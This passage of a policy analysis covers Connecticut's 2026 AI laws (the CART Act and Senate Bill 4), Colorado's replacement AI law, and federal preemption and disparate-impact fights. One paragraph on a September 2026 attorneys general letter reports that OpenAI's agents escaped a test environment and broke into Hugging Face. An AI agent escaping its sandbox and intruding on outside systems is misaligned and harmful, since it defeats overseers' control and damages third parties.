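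The replacement applies to automated tools that "materially influence" a decision. Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. It is stricter than the old law in one respect, because it removed conditional exemptions for some federally regulated companies, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) points out. EPIC still objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many industries likely to use these tools are exempt.

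Business groups can cite Colorado as evidence that a broad AI law is hard to carry out politically, but not as evidence of what such a law costs, because the 2024 version never took effect. Colorado also did not decide that existing law was enough, since its legislators removed most of the internal paperwork but kept the rights that a rejected applicant would use. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

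### Rights that people cannot use

A right is of little use to people who do not know that software was used to assess them. Colorado kept its notice requirement for this reason, which is also the best reply to CBIA. The Hartford woman's screening score counted an eviction case she had won. Civil rights law covers her case, but she will probably never use it if the landlord tells her only that the apartment has gone to someone else, because she will have no reason to suspect a score, ask for the data behind it or complain to the CHRO.

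The CHRO itself did not think existing law was enough. Its executive director, Tanya Hughes, testified for Senate Bill 2 in 2025, arguing that AI trained on records of past discrimination can repeat it and needs consistent oversight. Because the CHRO decides discrimination complaints, its view on whether new rules are needed deserves more weight than the views of most witnesses.

Some existing laws do require notice. Under federal credit reporting law, for example, a landlord or lender who rejects someone because of a consumer report must say so. Hiring software that ranks résumés without using such a report can fall outside that rule. CBIA could answer that the state should close only this gap, which would be close to the disclosure rules it supported in 2025. But a rejected applicant cannot tell from a notice whether a tool rejects Black applicants more often than white ones, and Colorado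 dropped the assessments that might have shown this.

Better data could settle much of the disagreement. The new Colorado law and California's rules on automated decisions apply from January 2027, and Connecticut's notice rules for hiring software follow in October 2027. Researchers could then measure what businesses of different sizes spend on compliance and count how many stopped using a tool because of the rules. If small employers were paying tens of thousands of dollars a year just to send notices and explanations, CBIA's case would be much stronger.

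The CHRO could test the case for going beyond existing law by recording whether each complaint involves an automated tool and comparing the numbers before and after employers begin sending notices. Few complaints about AI today could mean that the tools rarely discriminate, or that people do not know about them. A rise in well-founded complaints after the notices would mean that existing law had been missing cases because people lacked information. If applicants received the notices and few valid complaints followed, the case for going beyond existing law would be weaker, at least for harms that an individual can recognize.

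## The case for AI-specific laws, and what Connecticut enacted in 2026

Most supporters of AI-specific laws in Connecticut agreed with Tong that existing law covers AI. Consumer Reports (2025) wrote to legislators that consumer protection and civil rights laws "no doubt apply to AI products". But it argued that cases are difficult to bring because outsiders cannot see how the systems reach their results, and because software now does part of the decision-making once done by people whose intent could be proved.

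Antidiscrimination law also mostly applies after the harm is done, and it usually depends on a complaint from someone who may not know software was involved. An employer can use a program to rank several thousand applicants without checking whether it favors men. If a case succeeds, most of the people turned away will have moved on by then. Supporters of new laws therefore wanted businesses to test such systems in advance and tell people about them. The privacy group EPIC (2025) supported Senate Bill 2 mainly for its transparency rules and individual rights, which it wanted to apply to decisions about jobs, university admission, mortgages, rent and insurance.

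This account slightly understates the protections in existing law, because federal credit reporting law already requires notices. The CTDPA also requires some businesses to write a data protection assessment before risky uses of personal data. But both laws help least in hiring, partly because the CTDPA's definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context. The argument for a new notice law is therefore strongest for hiring.

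Unions wanted more than a notice requirement. In March 2026, Diego Flores Romero and Karley Nadolski, Yale law students whose clinic represents the union federation Connecticut AFL-CIO, supported a separate employment bill, Senate Bill 435. They also asked legislators to strengthen its enforcement and transparency provisions (*Testimony of Diego Flores Romero and Karley Nadolski*, 2026). The bill would have required human oversight and regular independent bias audits, and let workers sue, according to LegiPlex's *Connecticut Senate Bill SB00435* (2026). The legislature did not enact it.

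The year before, a coalition of civil rights groups that included the NAACP's state conference had made a broader request, asking Connecticut to prohibit the sale or use of discriminatory AI decision systems, according to the ACLU of Connecticut. A ban on sales would have applied directly to vendors, whose liability under existing law is less certain than that of employers or landlords who use the systems. A joint statement published by the ACLU of Connecticut (2025) also asked legislators to let the attorney general issue rules interpreting the new law. Unlike the memorandum, such rules could have been legally binding on businesses.

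### Senate Bill 2

James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Milford, was Senate Bill 2's main author. He worked on it with legislators from Colorado, Texas, Alaska, Georgia and Virginia, Insurance Journal (2024) reported. According to the Connecticut Senate Democrats, Maroney described the 2024 version as combining "reasonable safeguards" with economic development, an online AI academy and ideas for using AI in state services.

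The safeguards were the disputed part of the bill. They applied to consequential decisions, meaning those with a serious effect on someone's life, in areas including employment, housing and health (Scherer, 2024, *Testimony for the Connecticut Senate General Law Committee*). According to testimony quoted by the Hartford Business Journal, the bill would have required businesses to document how they used AI in such decisions, as well as requiring assessments, risk management and explanations.

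The bill's central term was "algorithmic discrimination". The 2024 text (Connecticut General Assembly, 2024) excluded a company's own testing for bias from its definition of the term. Without that exception, running a biased system just to measure its bias might have counted as a violation. The definition also excluded using AI to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

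The Senate passed the bill in both 2024 and 2025, but the House did not vote on it either year, most likely because Lamont opposed it. In 2025 he proposed Senate Bill 1249, which would have amended CUTPA to state that using AI is no defense to a discrimination claim. It would also have let residents sue, MLex reported. That bill also failed, Inside Investigator reported.

Lamont's bill required much less of businesses than Maroney's because it added no duty to test a system or assess its impact. But the rule he proposed applied beyond employment, unlike the one the state enacted a year later.

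### How the 2026 bills passed

By 2026 the debate was more about technical provisions than about whether to regulate AI, according to a news report in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). Maroney and Senate Majority Leader Bob Duff co-sponsored Senate Bill 5, on AI and online safety, and Senate Bill 4, on privacy and pricing. Neither bill revived Senate Bill 2's general duties for consequential decisions.

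Senate Bill 5 also shrank on its way through the legislature. Its original statement of purpose, in the General Assembly's record, proposed an AI policy office and a rule against using AI to impair collective bargaining agreements, but the final law includes neither. Even so, Privacy World wrote that both bills seemed unlikely to pass before the session ended on May 6.

| Step | Senate Bill 5 | Senate Bill 4 |
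|---|---|---|
| Senate passed it | April 21, 2026 | April 23, 2026 |
| House passed it | May 1 | May 4 |
| Received its public act number | May 11 (26-15) | May 14 (26-64) |
| Lamont signed it | May 27 | May 27 |

These dates come from the legislature's records, and some published accounts differ. CBIA's *Connecticut Regulates AI in Employment Decision Making* (2026) says the legislature passed Senate Bill 5 on May 11, but that is the day the bill became a numbered public act. The law firm Holland & Knight dates Lamont's signature to May 29, but the printed law, like those records, gives May 27.

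The name "CART Act" does not appear in the law itself, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). The employment lawyer Schwartz (2026) calls the new name a rebranding in *AI Responsibility and Transparency Act*. Tong's office also uses the new name.

### What employers must tell people

The CART Act's employment rules cover "automated employment-related decision technology", which means any technology that processes personal data and produces an output (such as a score, ranking or recommendation) that is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. A factor is substantial if it "meaningfully alters the outcome" for the person concerned. Ordinary software such as a spreadsheet or spellchecker falls outside the definition unless it makes or materially influences the decision.

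The rules apply to decisions on hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal, training and the terms of a job, but not to decisions about scheduling, productivity monitoring or workplace safety. These exclusions are a significant loss for unions, since the teachers' union AFT had named scheduling as one of its concerns in March.

The words "meaningfully alters the outcome" will probably cause disputes. If software ranks an applicant 300th and the recruiter stops reading after the 40th, the ranking clearly altered the outcome. If the recruiter reads every file and also sees a score, it is much harder to tell whether the score changed the outcome. The employer makes that judgment first, and if it wrongly concludes that the score did not matter, it sends no notice and the applicant never learns there was anything to dispute.

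When a tool is meant to interact with people, as in an automated interview, the employer must tell them so in plain language unless it is obvious. When the tool is a substantial factor in a decision, the employer must also send a written notice before making the decision. The notice must include:

- the fact that the employer uses the tool, the tool's purpose and the kind of decision involved
- the tool's trade name
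- the categories of personal data it will process, their sources and how they will be assessed
- contact information for the employer

The trade name may be the most useful item, because people rejected by different employers could use it to find out that the same product had assessed them all. The attorney general, who has to show a practice or pattern to sue under section 3-129g, could use it the same way.

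A vendor that marketed or sold the tool for employment decisions must give employers the information they need for these notices. The vendor can agree by contract to take over the employer's duties. Either company may withhold trade secrets, but must disclose that it is doing so and on what basis.

The Act does not require an employer to test the tool for bias, explain a rejection, let the applicant correct the data, or have a human review the result. Some summaries suggest otherwise, including *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation*, a Holland & Knight alert by Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), which lists both an explanation and a chance to correct data. Neither is in the enacted text. The alert probably describes an earlier draft, since it also refers to an automated decision "process", the word in the bill's original statement of purpose, where the Act uses "technology".

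### When the notices begin, and who enforces them

In September 2026 the Connecticut Attorney General listed the written notice among rights beginning on October 1, 2026. Marmor and colleagues correctly date the employment duties to October 2027. The sections on notices took effect in October 2026, but they apply only to an employer who deploys a tool "on or after October 1, 2027", so no employer has to send a notice before then. The attorney general's list also includes the new chatbot rules for children, which do not take effect until January 1, 2027.

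It is unclear whether the Act covers tools that employers were already using before the deadline. The Act defines "deploy" as putting a tool into use, so an employer that started using one in 2026 could argue that it did not deploy the tool after the deadline. But the section on written notices refers to deploying a tool to generate an output for a decision about a particular employee or applicant, which suggests that each new use counts. This reading fits the purpose of the law better, because the other would exempt every employer that bought its software early.

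Only the attorney general can enforce the notice rules, so an applicant who receives no notice cannot sue. A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive trade practice under CUTPA. For violations through December 31, 2027, the attorney general may first notify the company and give it 60 days to fix the problem. This cure period covers only the first three months of the notice duties, which start in October 2027. It is also optional, so he could apparently sue without offering it.

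### Why AI is no defense

The CART Act also changed the state's employment discrimination statutes, and this part did take effect on October 1, 2026. An employer's use of an automated tool "shall not be a defense" to a discrimination complaint. Employees and applicants can rely on this themselves by filing a complaint with the CHRO and later going to court.

If Tong is right, this provision only restates existing law. It covers complaints against employers and their agents, but legislators did not add it to the neighboring provisions on employment agencies and unions, or to the laws on housing and credit. A landlord might argue from this omission that the defense is still available elsewhere, but the argument would be weak because no statute created the defense.

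A second change, which may matter more, is that the CHRO or a court may now consider as evidence whether an employer tested for bias, how good and recent the tests were, what they found and how the employer responded. An employer that found and fixed a problem can use this in its favor, but if it found a problem and kept using the tool, the test results can be used against it. Some employers might conclude that it is safer not to test, and the Act does not specify the consequences of that choice. The CTDPA is clearer, because it makes a lack of anti-bias testing relevant to claims of discrimination against consumers.

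### Layoffs, whistleblowers, chatbots and state agencies

Federal law requires larger employers to give advance notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. Since October 1, 2026, an employer that sends such a notice to Connecticut's Labor Department must also disclose whether the layoffs are related to its use of AI "or another technological change". Unless the department's form separates AI from other technological changes, the answers will not show how many layoffs involved AI. They will also exclude layoffs too small to need a federal notice. A University of Connecticut institute must report by January 1, 2027 on better ways to track job losses from AI.

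The whistleblower rules protect employees of "frontier developers", companies that train AI models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These companies may not punish safety staff for reporting a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. By January 1, 2027, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also set up an anonymous reporting channel. The maximum penalty is only $1,000 per violation, but the attorney general can also ask a court to order compliance.

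From January 1, 2027, companion chatbots must detect signs of suicide or self-harm and refer users to help. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from claiming to be human. If users could mistake a chatbot for a person, the operator must display a notice that it is not one, either constantly or every hour for minors and every three hours for adults. Operators must have measures to prevent sexual or romantic conversations with users they know or have reason to believe are under 18, and to prevent manipulative tactics against those users, such as feigning loneliness when a child tries to leave. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules.

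The Act is stricter with state agencies than with private employers. Agencies must follow standards set by two state departments when they use AI to deliver public benefits or in ways that materially affect people's rights or safety. An agency that acquires an AI system must complete an impact assessment and publish it at least 60 days before deploying the system. Senate Bill 2 would have required similar assessments from businesses. The agency requirement also partly makes up for the attorney general's inability to sue state agencies under section 3-129g.

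### Senate Bill 4

The second law, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Privacy and Protection* (2026), regulates the personal data that many automated decisions depend on. It prohibits the sale of precise location data and requires businesses that use facial recognition for security to post signs. It also gives people control over the genetic data they provide to testing companies. The companies may not share that data with a customer's employer or with health, life or long-term care insurers.

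From January 1, 2027, data brokers must register with the Department of Consumer Protection to sell or license personal data. Registration costs $2,500 a year. By July 2028, the department must create a system that lets a resident send all registered brokers a single request to delete the resident's data. From October 2028, brokers must check the system at least every 45 days. Connecticut is the second state with a law of this kind, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm*.

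The deletion system will be of limited use to someone with a misleading record in a tenant-screening file. Companies that compile consumer reports are exempt for activities that federal credit reporting law already regulates, and that law covers many tenant-screening reports.

The law also bars retailers and food delivery services from surveillance pricing, which means setting a customized price for one person based on personal data collected through technology. Other businesses that use personal data to raise a price they advertise online must display the notice "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED BY A PRICE SETTING DEVICE USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Ordinary loyalty discounts remain legal, as do price differences that reflect real costs or changes in supply and demand. Consumer Reports welcomed the law's passage.

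Insurers and banks are exempt from both pricing rules, as are other financial institutions to the extent that federal financial privacy law covers them. The rules therefore do not apply to mortgage rates or insurance premiums, where a personalized price may cost someone the most. The ban does not cover landlords because they are not retailers of goods. It is unclear whether an apartment counts as a "consumer service" under the notice rule.

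### What changed for each kind of decision

The memorandum treats housing, employment, credit and insurance much alike. The two 2026 laws treat them very differently.

| Decision | Existing law, according to the memorandum | Added by the CART Act | Added by Senate Bill 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | State and federal civil rights laws; CTDPA and CUTPA where they apply | No duties for private landlords | Data broker rules, with an exemption for regulated consumer reports |
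| Employment | State and federal civil rights laws; CUTPA for deceptive claims by vendors | Notices from October 2027; AI no defense; evidence of bias testing; reporting of AI-related layoffs | Genetic testing companies may not give a person's data to their employer |
| Credit | State and federal civil rights laws; CTDPA and CUTPA where they apply | No duties for lenders | Banks and most other lenders exempt from the pricing rules |
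| Insurance | Civil rights laws; CTDPA and CUTPA where they apply | No duties for insurers | Insurers exempt from the pricing rules; limits on their access to genetic data |

Of the four areas, only employment gained duties written for automated decisions. A private landlord, lender or insurer can adopt a new scoring tool without sending any notice under the CART Act. The act leaves out most of what Senate Bill 2 originally covered, but it adds notices in the area where existing law provided the fewest.

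Under the 2025 amendments to the CTDPA, a person refused housing because of profiling can, where feasible, ask for the reason, correct wrong data and have the decision reevaluated, a right that job applicants lack. Senate Bill 4 kept that right with a small change in wording. Borrowers and insurance customers can ask for the reason and review the data, but have no right to a new decision. These rights apply only if the CTDPA covers the business, and many financial companies are exempt.

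A job applicant will be told about the software before the decision, but neither law gives the applicant a right to an explanation afterward. A renter may be entitled to an explanation but not be told about the software beforehand. The Hartford woman whose score counted an eviction case she had won could have the record corrected and her application reconsidered if the CTDPA covers her landlord.

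## The federal case against state AI rules and disparate-impact claims

The Trump administration objects to state regulation of AI on two grounds. It argues that fifty different sets of AI rules obstruct a national market, and that disparate-impact liability pushes businesses toward decisions based on race or sex. The first argument concerns laws written for AI, such as the CART Act, and hardly affects Tong's memorandum, which relies on older laws. The second, which also applies to decisions landlords and employers make without AI, is a bigger problem for Tong because many claims about biased software depend on disparate impact.

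### The argument for one national market

President Trump made the market argument in Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that a patchwork of state regimes makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups, and that some states regulate beyond their borders. In March 2026, the White House added that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with foreign policy and national security implications, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

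The argument is strongest for the training of large models. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, and it can't easily build separate versions for Connecticut and Texas. The strictest state would then set the rule for the whole country, and two states could make incompatible demands. Some Democrats agree, including Rep. Scott Peters of California, who wanted uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026).

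The argument is weaker when applied to how a local business uses an AI tool. Landlords and employers already follow housing and employment laws that differ by state, and national chains cope with the differences. A Hartford landlord's decision about an applicant also has little effect on anyone in Texas.

### The argument against disparate impact

Trump made the second argument earlier, in Executive Order 14281 of April 23, 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that disparate-impact liability all but forces businesses into "racial balancing". An employer cannot be sure that a court will accept its reasons for using a test, so the safest course may be to adjust the results until every group does equally well. Software makes that easier because a vendor can retune a model until the pass rates match.

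This has happened in Connecticut, in a case that did not involve software. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates and the city feared a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled for the mostly white firefighters who had sued. It held that discarding the results because of race was itself disparate treatment, unless the city had strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact suit. The Court did not decide whether disparate-impact liability violates the Constitution.

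Trump's order nonetheless overstates the danger. It describes "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes, but an employer can defend a test by showing that it is related to the job. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. The 1991 law also prohibits employers from adjusting test scores or cutoffs by race or sex.

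A business can often reduce a disparity without considering anyone's race. For example, if a screening company stops counting eviction cases that tenants won, its scores become more accurate for everyone. The federal argument is stronger when a business can close the gap only by treating groups differently.

### What the April 2025 order changed

The order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. It gave them 45 days to review pending investigations and lawsuits, and 90 days to review court orders and settlements that relied on the theory. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* describes this as pressure on agencies to ask courts to lift protections they had won. Trump also revoked presidential approval for parts of the Justice Department's regulations on discrimination by organizations that receive federal money.

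The order left the civil rights statutes unchanged, so private plaintiffs can still sue under them, and so can states where the law allows. But Trump also told the US attorney general to determine whether federal law preempts state disparate-impact laws or whether those laws are unconstitutional. That instruction threatens the memorandum more directly than anything in the later order on AI.

This kind of preemption claim would be hard to win. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act both preserve state antidiscrimination laws, except those that require or permit what the federal statute prohibits. The Justice Department would have to show that Connecticut's rules require discrimination, even though Title VII has its own disparate-impact rule. A constitutional claim would avoid that problem, but a court that accepted it would have trouble upholding Title VII's rule.

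### Changes at the housing, employment and consumer finance agencies

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) made the most extensive changes. Since September 2025, its fair housing staff have needed approval from political appointees before issuing a charge or a conciliation, according to NARFocus' *HUD Withdraws Fair Housing Guidance Documents* (2025). HUD also directed staff to focus on cases with the strongest evidence of intentional discrimination, American Banker's *Democratic AGs sue HUD over fair housing guidance* reports.

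That month HUD withdrew a series of guidance documents. HUD's *OGC Memo on Fair Housing Guidance* (2025) lists one from 2016 on criminal records, which had warned landlords that refusing everyone with a record could have an unlawful disparate impact. *HUD Withdraws Eight Fair Housing Notices* (Oberdorfer, 2026) reports that a further notice in April 2026 withdrew eight documents. NLIHC's *Memo to Members* reported that a new HUD rule on disparate impact was also under White House review by autumn 2025. But the Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act itself covers disparate impact, so HUD cannot abolish that liability by rewriting its rule.

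HUD also put pressure on state agencies. It helps pay for their housing investigations if it certifies their laws as substantially equivalent to the federal act. In guidance, HUD (2025) warned that agencies could lose this certification if their laws protect people on additional grounds, such as source of income or gender identity, both of which Connecticut law covers. If the CHRO lost its certification, it would lose federal money but keep its powers under state law.

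Fifteen states and the District of Columbia sued over this guidance in March 2026, according to National Law Review's *State AGs Sue HUD Over Guidance Narrowing Fair Housing Enforcement* (2026). They allege in their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that HUD is trying to make states abandon their own protections and is imposing unlawful conditions on federal funding.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, decided in September 2025 to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. Those workers can still sue, but they must find a lawyer and gather evidence without the agency's help. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from its rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

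### Why withdrawing guidance does not repeal a statute

Tong replies in the memorandum that the Fair Housing Act, Title VII and the Americans with Disabilities Act remain in force whatever guidance an agency withdraws. He is correct, because only Congress can repeal those statutes, and guidance just explains how an agency interprets them.

HUD said much the same in its *Notice of the Withdrawal of FHEO Guidance Documents* (2025), which justified the withdrawals partly on the ground that guidance generally does not bind anyone or create substantive rights. If so, withdrawing it takes no such rights away. In April 2026, HUD urged those who might have violated the Fair Housing Act while following the old guidance to correct the problem immediately, according to NLIHC's *Memo to Members*.

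The reply is less persuasive for credit. A formal rule, unlike guidance, can have the force of law, and Title VII expressly provides for disparate-impact claims while the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not. A change to the federal credit rule could therefore weaken federal claims against lenders, though it would not alter Connecticut's law on credit discrimination.

Tong's point also doesn't replace the lost federal enforcement. States and private plaintiffs now have to do more of the investigating, obtain more of the data and pay for more of the statistical analysis themselves. JD Supra's *The HUD Administration One Year Review* predicts that HUD's retreat may make little practical difference where state law is strong and state agencies are active. Connecticut has strong laws, but its attorney general is not yet known to have brought a case over an AI decision in housing.

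### What the December 2025 order changed

Executive Order 14365 is about "State AI laws", and the only one it describes is Colorado's 2024 act. It set several federal bodies to work:

- The attorney general had to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws.
- States on that list would lose access to some money from a federal broadband program, and agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
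- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs".

Commerce missed its deadline of March 11, 2026, and had not published the list by late April, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The threat may still have had an effect, since MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the possible loss of broadband money led Virginia legislators to hold back. Connecticut nevertheless passed two laws that spring.

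The order did not repeal or suspend any state law. Connecticut's civil rights laws, CUTPA and the Connecticut Antitrust Act are not AI laws in the ordinary sense, so Commerce probably could not list them.

### How preemption works

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. Preemption can happen in three ways. Congress can state in a statute that the statute displaces state law. Congress can regulate a subject so thoroughly that it leaves states no room to add their own rules. Or the two laws can conflict, either because a business cannot obey both or because the state law defeats the purpose of the federal one.

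Each case requires a federal law, normally a statute or a regulation that Congress authorized. An executive order is an instruction to federal officials, and it can override state law only if the president is using power granted by Congress or the Constitution. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), President George W. Bush had instructed state courts to give effect to an international court's ruling about Mexican prisoners. The Supreme Court held that his instruction did not displace Texas's rules of criminal procedure.

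In his order, Trump asks White House advisers to draft legislation that would preempt state AI laws, which suggests that the order does not preempt them itself.

The FTC's attempt raises a closer question because it rests on a federal statute, the FTC Act. On July 1, 2026, the commission voted 2-0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no such authority, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Even a final statement would be only the agency's opinion, and a court would have to decide whether a conflict exists.

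The statement could also affect Connecticut through CUTPA, under which the state's courts are to be guided by the FTC's interpretations of the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices. A company could cite the statement when defending a CUTPA case, but the judge would be free to disagree with the FTC.

Companies can also challenge a state law under the Constitution without claiming preemption. A federal court has enjoined New York's law on rent-pricing software, for example. But the Supreme Court made it harder to argue that a state is regulating beyond its borders in 2023, when it upheld California's restrictions on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

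### The suit against Colorado

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its 2024 AI law on April 9, 2026. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI accused the state of burdening interstate commerce, writing a vague law and violating equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24. It was the first time the federal government had directly joined a case against a state AI law, according to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026).

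The department's equal protection complaint combined the administration's hostility to state AI laws with its objection to disparate impact. The Justice Department (2026) alleged that Colorado was requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex, which would push them to discriminate. It also objected that the law exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Connecticut's Senate Bill 2 had a similar exception, so it might have faced the same challenge if it had passed.

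Colorado replaced the law in May, before any court ruled on these claims, and dropped the duty of care that was the department's main target.

The case shows how the administration might attack Tong's approach. The administration could hardly call Connecticut's fair housing law an AI regulation, but it could argue that any disparate-impact rule pushes businesses to consider race. That argument would be harder to sustain against the fair housing law than against Colorado's law, because Colorado required companies to prevent disparities in advance, while a landlord facing an ordinary disparate-impact claim can still justify the practice.

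### What Congress has considered

Congress could preempt state law, which Trump's orders cannot do, but the main proposals of 2025 and 2026 all left some room for generally applicable law.

| Proposal | State rules it would displace | Treatment of generally applicable law |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Regulation of AI models, AI systems and automated decisions, for ten years | Spared if it treats AI like comparable systems |
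| White House framework, March 2026 | Regulation of AI development, and undue burdens on lawful AI use | Some state authority preserved |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, for three years | Expressly spared |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers for transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | Expressly spared if it does not target AI developers |

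The moratorium was the broadest attempt, but senators voted 99-1 to remove it from a budget bill, according to the Center for American Progress. That November, House Republican leaders considered using the annual defense bill to override state AI laws, but that attempt did not become law either.

According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, the White House framework of March 2026 preserves some state authority over generally applicable laws. The framework also says states should not penalize AI developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Depending on how Congress wrote that rule, it might protect a screening vendor whose customer discriminates.

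Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says that "development" in the draft means what a developer does before deploying a model. The draft leaves in place general laws, remedies developed by the courts, and state rules on how people use or deploy AI, according to a summary quoted in The Hill's *House drops 300-page AI framework draft* (2026).

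On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the preemption provision, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

The two sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026), states could still rely on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy laws to regulate those who use or deploy AI. States could also keep laws protecting minors and rules for their own agencies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026), the sponsors had in mind the California, New York and Illinois statutes on advanced AI models.

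### Why the memorandum would outlast some AI statutes

Most of these proposals would displace a law based on what it specifically regulates. A fair housing law prohibits a landlord from discriminating, whether the landlord uses a score, a spreadsheet or intuition. It does not specifically regulate how anyone develops a model, so the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would not displace it.

The June draft would have limited Colorado's 2024 law more. It would probably have suspended the law's duty of care for three years, because that duty would affect how vendors design and test a system before selling it.

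Connecticut's hiring-notice requirements are specific to AI, but they regulate an employer's use of a tool, so they would probably survive both 2026 bills. They probably would not have survived the 2025 moratorium, which covered automated decisions. The CART Act's rules for frontier developers are closer to the FRONTIER Act's subject matter. Those rules concern whistleblowers, while the federal bill covers disclosure, outside audits and reports to government, but a developer could still argue that the two overlap.

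A general law may also become vulnerable to challenge if an attorney general uses it too ambitiously. If Tong used CUTPA to demand that every vendor test its models in a particular way before release, the vendors could argue that he was in effect regulating AI development. A suit over a false advertisement or a discriminatory rejection would be much less open to that argument.

### The attorneys general's letters to Congress

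On November 25, 2025, Tong joined a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general in opposing the plan to add a ban on state AI laws to the defense bill. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Pushes Back on Potential State AI Law Ban* (2025), the coalition cited scams against older people, harmful conversations between chatbots and children, and state laws against deceptive election content and robocalls. They argued that state laws had to fill the gap left by the lack of federal protections.

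That argument is in tension with the memorandum Tong issued three months later. If existing law already covers AI, a supporter of preemption can say that states would lose little by giving up AI-specific rules. Tong can answer that existing law applies but leaves gaps, which is consistent with his support for new legislation. That would be a concession, however, because the memorandum's main message is how much existing law covers.

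In the letter of September 23, 2026, twenty-six attorneys general, led by Letitia James of New York, asked Congress to regulate the most advanced AI systems after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a repository for AI models. They wanted federal experts to oversee safety testing and the government to investigate incidents and publish its findings. They also said any federal law should leave state AI laws intact and let state officials enforce it, Connecticut Daily Intel reported. Tong said Connecticut was doing what it could through legislation and litigation but needed "coherent, cohesive leadership from Washington".

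The FRONTIER Act would meet only part of that request. It would let state attorneys general who opt in seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continues, but it would also displace some of the state laws the letter asked Congress to preserve.

### After the midterm elections

As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempted state AI laws, and no court had ruled on the Justice Department's or the FTC's theory. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). Technology companies still want a single national rulebook, but *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) says they lost that fight in the Senate and in Connecticut.

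On November 19 Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to "floor preemption", which would override state laws weaker than the federal law and leave more protective ones in force. This would suit Connecticut better than the July text, but someone would have to decide which law is more protective when state and federal law protect people in different ways. For example, a state might require fewer audits than Congress but give whistleblowers stronger rights.

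A bill of this kind would also need Trump's signature, and his December order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, whereas a floor would let states keep adding burdens above it. If the two sides reached a deal, Tong could probably keep using Connecticut's general laws much as before. With or without a deal, the Justice Department could continue the attack on disparate impact, because it can bring a constitutional challenge without a new statute.

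## Tenant screening and hiring: who is liable when a vendor's software makes the recommendation

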